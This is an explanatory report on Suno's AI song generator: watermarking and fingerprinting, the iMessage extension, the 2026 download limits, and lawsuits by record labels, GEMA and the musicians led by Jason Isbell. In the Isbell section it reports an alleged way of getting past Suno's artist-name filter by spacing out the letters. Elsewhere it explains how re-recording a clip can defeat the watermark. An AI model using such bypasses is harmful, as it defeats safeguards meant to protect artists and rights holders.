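Fingerprinting software identifies a recording without adding anything to the music. It charts how strong each frequency is at each moment, picks out the most prominent peaks and records the distances between them. It then searches a database for a recording with many of the same peaks in the same arrangement. Shazam recognises songs in roughly this way. Mubert explains that YouTube's Content ID likewise compares uploads with a database of files from copyright owners.

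A fingerprint can identify a song only if someone has added that song to the database. A watermark does not require a database of songs, but it is missing from songs Suno made before it began adding the mark. Large changes of speed or pitch can make either method fail. If Tom learns the tune and sings it himself, his version will not contain the watermark, and an ordinary fingerprint will probably not match.

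Suppose Tom plays Maya's clip aloud and records it with a second phone. The first phone's speaker loses most of the bass, the room adds echo and noise, and the second phone compresses the result. The fingerprint will often still match, because the strongest peaks tend to remain. People do much the same when they use Shazam to identify a song in a noisy bar.

The watermark is more fragile. Noise is manageable because it averages out as the music does, but timing errors are harder to handle. If the two phones' clocks differ by 50 parts per million, the recording drifts by one sample every 20,000 samples, or about every half second, and by 66 samples over the whole clip. The simple detector soon multiplies the wrong pairs of values and misses the watermark. Better systems try slightly different speeds or use patterns that tolerate small shifts.

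Shulman says Suno's tools are durable and resistant to tampering, but he offers no figures, including for re-recorded clips. He promised the new watermark within weeks of 6 August, so clips from the first weeks of the iMessage extension probably lack it. The EU's AI Act gave Suno and other generative services already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to Music Business Worldwide.

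### The download rules in December 2026

On 2 December, Suno's *Turn Your Text Messages Into a Song. Free* still told free users that they got full songs every day "that you can download and share anywhere". That had been true in April, when Suno's *Royalty Free Music* explained how to download an MP3 on the free plan.

The promise no longer matches Suno's other pages. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) limits free users to seven trial downloads in total from 3 September, for personal use only. Mubert checked Suno's help pages on 14 October and found that only accounts opened before 3 September get the seven, while newer accounts get occasional trial downloads. Mubert sells a competing music generator, but two price trackers, *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* and CostBench, broadly agree, listing "No monthly song downloads" for the free plan in November.

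The text-message page is therefore almost certainly out of date. These were most likely the rules in force in early December:

| Plan | Downloads | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Free, account opened before 3 September 2026 | Up to 7 in total | No |
| Free, newer account | Occasional trial downloads | No |
| Pro | 20 a month | Yes, for downloaded songs |
| Premier | 60 a month, with no limit in Suno Studio | Yes, for downloaded songs |

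Suno Studio is the company's editing software for more serious music-making. The free plan allows seven downloads, although Warner's announcement suggested it would allow none. But free users can make ten songs a day, so someone who relied on the text-message page could use up all seven downloads on the first day.

The limits also cover songs made before September. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says that each song counts once, even if the user downloads it again in another format, and that unused downloads do not carry over to the next month. Subscribers can buy more downloads, but Mubert could not find a price in October.

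### What Maya and Tom may do with a clip

Suno does not appear to have published separate rules for iMessage clips, so the general ones presumably apply.

| Action | If Maya has a free plan | If Maya has a paid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Play the song or share it through Suno | Yes, without limit | Yes, without limit |
| Save it as a file | Only with a trial download | Yes, within her monthly limit |
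| Post it without earning money | Yes | Yes |
| Sell it or earn advertising money from it | No | Yes, after downloading it |

Tom can play the clip, but he is not allowed to record it. Suno's terms let people obtain songs only through download channels that Suno provides, and prohibit other methods such as recording or stream ripping. Tom has probably accepted these terms, because he needs the Suno app to hear the clip. Suno can suspend accounts for violations, but it has not explained how it would detect them. It seems unlikely to pursue Tom over a song about a restaurant table.

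It is also unclear how Maya would save a clip. Suno's download instructions start from the user's library, and the company has not said whether songs made in iMessage appear there. If they do not, she may be unable to download a clip even on a paid plan.

Suno's *What rights do I have with the free plan?* permits free users to share songs by link and use them in personal projects that make no money. Free users must also credit Suno, according to a machine-written summary of the new terms by ConductAtlas. A parent who wanted to earn advertising money, as Justice Washam did, would now need a paid plan and a paid download for each song.

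If Tom reworks Maya's song with Suno's Remix feature, nobody may use the result commercially, whichever plan they have. Suno has not said clearly whether Maya could make a song for free, then subscribe, download it and sell it. It used to base commercial rights on the plan a user had when making the song, but now ties them to downloads on a paid plan.

Permission to sell a song is also different from owning its copyright. Under its terms, Suno assigns subscribers whatever rights it has in their songs, but it may have none, because the US Copyright Office requires human authorship and does not consider a prompt enough by itself. Dynamoi, a music marketing company, found that Suno changed its help page in December 2025, just after the Warner agreement. Suno had told subscribers there that they owned their songs, but after the change it told them that they might receive commercial use rights.

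Users own any lyrics they wrote themselves, on every plan, according to Suno's *What if I have a free plan but wrote my own lyrics?*. Maya did not write Tom's message, so this rule does not give her ownership of his words. A single line about a reservation is probably too short for copyright to protect, but a long letter from an ex would not be.

Sharing by link also carries a privacy risk. In guidance from June 2025, Suno warned that songs shared by link are not private, that users cannot revoke a link after sharing it, and that anyone with access to a song may be able to reuse its prompt and lyrics. Suno has since updated that guidance. If sharing still works this way and the same applies to iMessage clips, someone who receives a clip might be able to read everything Maya pasted in.

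A song that plays inside a chat fits Warner's plan for free songs well, because people can hear and share it without having a file. But this doesn't establish that Suno built the extension because of the Warner agreement. Suno has not given the agreement as a reason, and free users could still download songs from the main app for seven weeks after the launch.

### The case for the limits and users' objections

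Suno says it set the limits to make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. Some people generate thousands of songs, upload them to streaming services and use bots to play them. Most services divide a pool of money according to each song's share of plays, so every fake play takes a little from real musicians and their labels. An artists' rights coalition called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory" earlier in 2026.

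According to figures Rick quotes from Deezer, fully AI-generated songs at times made up more than half of daily uploads to the service but only 1 to 3 per cent of listening. As many as 85 per cent of those songs' streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If Deezer paid for all of those streams, fraudsters would collect at most about 2.5 per cent of the money (0.85 × 3 per cent). Deezer says it excludes the fraudulent streams it detects.

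Labels probably also have a commercial reason for the limits. As long as a song stays on Suno, Suno can count how often people play it, charge for new features and share the revenue. It can't do this with a file on someone's computer. This is an inference from the labels' interests, and Warner may explain its reasons differently.

The limits raise the price of abuse. Before September, someone who wanted 1,000 songs a month needed two Pro subscriptions, for $20 in total. Each Pro subscription now includes 20 downloads, so the same person needs 50 subscriptions, for $500. But a single Premier subscription costs $30, allows up to 2,000 songs a month and includes unlimited downloads through Suno Studio. Rick objects that Suno has not explained why this route is safe. It may be too slow for mass export, or Suno may monitor it more closely.

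Rick mainly objects to how Suno presented the change. Suno and Warner had agreed on download limits in November 2025, but when Suno announced them in August, it described them as a measure against abuse and did not mention Warner. Rick accepts that the abuse is real but argues that Suno left out an important part of the story. This criticism is fair because, although both explanations can be true, subscribers could not have learned from the announcement that the limits were also part of a legal settlement.

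The size of the download limits also bothers some users. A Pro subscriber can make up to 500 songs a month and download 20, or 4 per cent. For Premier, the figure is 3 per cent outside Studio. Users discard many of those songs, so the limits are less severe than they look. They are harder on people with large collections. Mubert calculates that a Pro subscriber with 400 old songs would need 20 months to download them all.

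People who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads perhaps have the strongest grievance. Suno's FAQ addresses their situation, but the only option it lists is to cancel, and the terms do not require Suno to refund them. The retirement of the old models also affects subscribers, because anyone who relied on the sound of v5 can keep their existing songs but cannot make new ones with it.

There is little sign of a wider backlash. *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* analysed 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November. Eight complained about prices or paid features, three complained about the latest update, and 31 called the app enjoyable or recommended it. Shulman had predicted that the limits would not affect the vast majority of users, and people who only send clips to friends may never notice them. Free users who make text-to-song videos for TikTok are more likely to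 notice, because they need a file for every video.

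## The copyright lawsuits over Suno's music models

Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement and are still suing Suno in the United States. A German court ruled against Suno in a separate case on 31 July 2026, and a group of American musicians sued it on 31 August, both within seven weeks of the iMessage launch.

The disputes involve claims that Suno copied existing music to train its song models, that a model's output is too close to a particular song, and that Suno imitates an artist. Training happens before anyone types a prompt, so a rights holder can object to copying at that stage whatever the generated songs sound like. Musicians who object to imitation rely on other laws, because copyright does not protect a style, and a new song can sound like Jason Isbell without copying anything he wrote.

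A piece of recorded music has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. The German case is about compositions, while Universal and Sony are suing over recordings. In the US, copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, not imitations, however close, so record labels have a strong reason to focus on training.

None of the published accounts of these cases mentions the iMessage extension, and none of the claims they describe depends on it. The cases relate to the extension only through Suno's song models.

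### The Universal and Sony recordings

Record labels first sued Suno in June 2024, in federal court in Massachusetts. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists three plaintiffs: Sony Music Entertainment and two Universal companies, UMG Recordings and Capitol Records. They accuse Suno of downloading their recordings from YouTube and training its models on them.

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that Suno admits building its models from millions of recordings and using a tool called YT-DLP to get audio from YouTube. Suno denies that this was unlawful.

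The original case covers 560 recordings. The labels tried to add about 61,000 more, but Judge F. Dennis Saylor said these belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). On 18 September, the labels filed that case over 60,202 recordings.

US law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringed, so the number of recordings matters. At that rate, the original 560 recordings would cost Suno $84 million and the 60,202 about $9 billion, more than its $5.4 billion valuation in June. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the 60,202 would cost about $45 million. Suno also disputes the validity of the labels' copyright registrations, which could reduce the number of recordings eligible for these damages.

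The second lawsuit also covers the newer models. In *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Campbell (2026) reports the labels' argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

### Fair use and lost licensing income

Suno's main defence is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. Songs are creative works and Suno appears to have copied whole recordings, so the second and third factors probably favour the labels, and the argument is mostly about purpose and market effect.

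Suno says that any copying was done to make a new product, in a back-end process that the public never saw. The company also says it wants to help people create "brand new songs" and not replicas of existing ones. If the models learned only general patterns, such as how a chorus usually follows a verse, the training copies did not replace any recording that someone might have played.

The labels answer that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it trained on, as Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* explains. Suno generates new songs that listeners and video makers can use in place of older ones, whereas a search engine that copies books to help readers find them does not produce more books.

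This kind of harm, called market dilution, does not require any generated song to resemble a particular recording. It is hard to measure, but the effect on streaming still appears small, since fully AI-generated songs make up 1 to 3 per cent of listening, according to Deezer. The effect on background music for videos may be larger.

Rights holders also say they lost licence fees. GEMA, the German collecting society that sued Suno in Munich, says Suno ignored repeated requests to license its members' songs. Suno could object that this argument is circular, because a rights holder loses a fee only if the law required Suno to pay one, which is the question before the court. But Suno can less easily argue that licences are impractical now that it has them from Warner and BMG.

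The labels also have a claim under section 1201(a) of US copyright law, which forbids people to bypass technology that controls access to a work. This claim could succeed even if the training was fair use. It concerns what the industry calls YouTube's "rolling cipher". YouTube scrambles part of the information a computer needs to fetch a video's audio, and its player unscrambles it using steps that YouTube changes from time to time. Suno disputes that section 1201(a) covers the cipher. The labels' difficulty is that anyone can play most YouTube videos for free, so the cipher arguably prevents copying rather than access.

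Suno also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music. On 30 October, it asked the court to pause the second case until Saylor rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The same day, Saylor set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions that could decide the first case without a trial. The fair use question was therefore still open in December 2026, and a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

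### The Munich ruling

GEMA represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued Suno in January 2025 over six compositions, but not their lyrics: "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5".

GEMA's testers gave Suno's v3.5 and v4 models the title, original lyrics and musical style of each song. They ran the same prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the most similar results, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the judgment. GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that the results largely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm.

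Suno argued that the songs were not recognisable in the output and that its models contain only learned patterns. It blamed any similarity on GEMA's prompts, which it called complex and aimed at infringement. The Munich Regional Court disagreed and found four acts of infringement, which The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists.

| Act | Country | The court's main reason |
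|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training | United States | It was not fair use |
| Storing the songs in the models | Germany | The models had memorised them |
| Offering the models to the public | Germany | Many people could call up the songs |
| Generating similar songs | Germany | The originals were recognisable, and Suno was responsible |

The finding about storage is perhaps the most surprising, because a song model contains no audio file of "Daddy Cool". But training can make each successive audio token of a song so probable that the model rebuilds a recognisable version. The judges compared this to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard some detail. The English High Court found no memorisation in an image model in Getty Images v Stability AI, so courts may reach different answers for different models.

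Suno also relied on a German exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court held that copies inside a model do not serve analysis and that, in any case, Suno had not obtained the songs lawfully.

Unusually, the German judges also applied US law to the training in the United States and decided all four fair use factors against Suno. The law firm Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains how the judges distinguished two American rulings that AI companies often cite, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In those cases, the authors had not shown that the AI models' output closely resembled their books.

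The ruling does not bind Saylor, and its reasoning may not help the American labels much. The Munich judges relied heavily on near copies of six songs, while the labels' main argument is that even original AI songs compete with their recordings.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six compositions without permission, including for training in the United States. Suno must also disclose the extent of its infringement and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* says that, in practice, Suno now needs a licence for GEMA's whole repertoire. That conclusion is reasonable for training, since the court's logic would apply to any song Suno took from YouTube. To prove memorisation, though, GEMA would presumably have to test each song.

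Both law firms wrote that the judgment was not final, and no one appears to have reported an appeal. In Germany, the losing side normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full judgment. On 7 September, The Freelance described the judgment's 30 pages on fair use, so the deadline had probably passed by December. Suno very likely appealed, as OpenAI did after losing a similar case to GEMA, but if it did not, the ruling is now final.

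The judges did not examine v4.5-all or v5.5, the main free and paid models when the extension launched. GEMA's test might not work on Suno's current service, because Suno says it now blocks lyrics that match existing works.

### The Isbell class action

Jason Isbell, a six-time Grammy winner, sued Suno in Boston with three other musicians: David Lowery of the band Camper Van Beethoven, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle. *Class Action Complaint* (Isbell, Lowery and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing Suno to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb individuals into a collective.

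Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* reports that the musicians' lawsuit has 17 counts but no copyright claim. The suit relies mainly on the right of publicity, which in many US states lets people control the commercial use of their name and identity. The musicians do not claim to own Americana or any other genre.

When someone typed "jason isbell" into v5, Suno produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell", with fingerpicked guitar and what the plaintiffs say is Isbell's clear voice and country twang. Given the name "Camper Van Beethoven", v5.5 generated quirky alternative rock in the style of the late 1980s. This is the only one of the three cases with reported tests of v5.5.

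Suno answers that its software turns names into descriptions, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). "Paper Bell" is consistent with this, because a request for Americana with a fingerpicked guitar could easily produce such a song. The plaintiffs can reply that Suno still uses Isbell's name to choose the description. They also say users can get past the filter by typing spaces between the letters of a name.

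A later example is harder for Suno to explain. According to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that when a prompt named the salsa bandleader Willie Colón, v6 put his name in the lyrics. If so, some part of Suno's software still had the name, perhaps the language model that writes the lyrics.

On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared a prompt that names an artist to a producer asking a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argued that the First Amendment protects this use of a name. They also argued that Congress chose not to protect artistic styles, so states should not do so indirectly. The producer comparison works well for the person typing the prompt but is less convincing for Suno, which charges many of its users for the resulting song.

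The musicians also accuse Suno of breaking an Illinois privacy law by storing "voiceprints" without written consent. They say its software measured singers' pitch, breathing and formants, the resonances that help give a voice its character. Shulman's statement that the song model does not separate voices from instruments is some evidence against this claim, but Suno could have measured the voices while preparing the training data.

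On 24 November, another 16 plaintiffs joined, including The Chicks and the estates of Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Their addition may answer Suno's objection that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion because the new complaint had replaced the one Suno had challenged. Houghton describes her as keeping the case alive, but she does not appear to have ruled on Suno's main arguments, and Suno can file a new motion. No court is reported to have approved the proposed class.

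### Whether it matters that a clip is short, private and unsold

The training claims hardly depend on what Maya does with a clip, because Suno had copied the recordings before she wrote to Tom about the dinner reservation.

Her clip could matter slightly to fair use. Nobody would have bought a commercial recording about Tom's restaurant table, so the clip probably costs Universal and Sony nothing. If all of Suno's output were like her clip, the labels would have a weak case for market dilution. But the same models also make full songs that subscribers can sell, and a court would consider those too.

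Even a 30-second clip may infringe copyright if it resembles a protected song. Thirty seconds is long enough for a chorus, and the Munich court protected the refrain of "Mambo No. 5" by itself. US law excuses trivial copying, a defence Suno has raised against the labels, but the test is how much of the original someone took, not how long the new song is.

Privacy would help Maya more than Suno. Sending a song to one friend is not normally a public performance, but the Munich court found that Suno communicated the six songs to the public by making them available through its models. It also held Suno, not the person who typed the prompts, responsible for the output. The fact that Maya sells nothing doesn't help Suno much either, because Suno charges for subscriptions.

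The risk is low for a joke between friends. GEMA got its near copies by entering the songs' original lyrics, and Tom's text about a table is not the lyric of a famous song. Maya would be more likely to get a near copy if she pasted in the words of "Forever Young" for Tom's birthday. Suno's lyric filter should stop her, if it works in the extension.

If she instead asked for a dinner song in the style of Jason Isbell, he would have little reason to pursue her under the right of publicity, because she is not using his name to sell anything. Isbell and the other musicians object to Suno's commercial use of their names, which happens whenever its software turns a name into a song. The clip's length is no protection, because a listener may recognise a singer within a few seconds. The voiceprint claim does not depend on the clip, because it concerns data that Suno allegedly stored during training.
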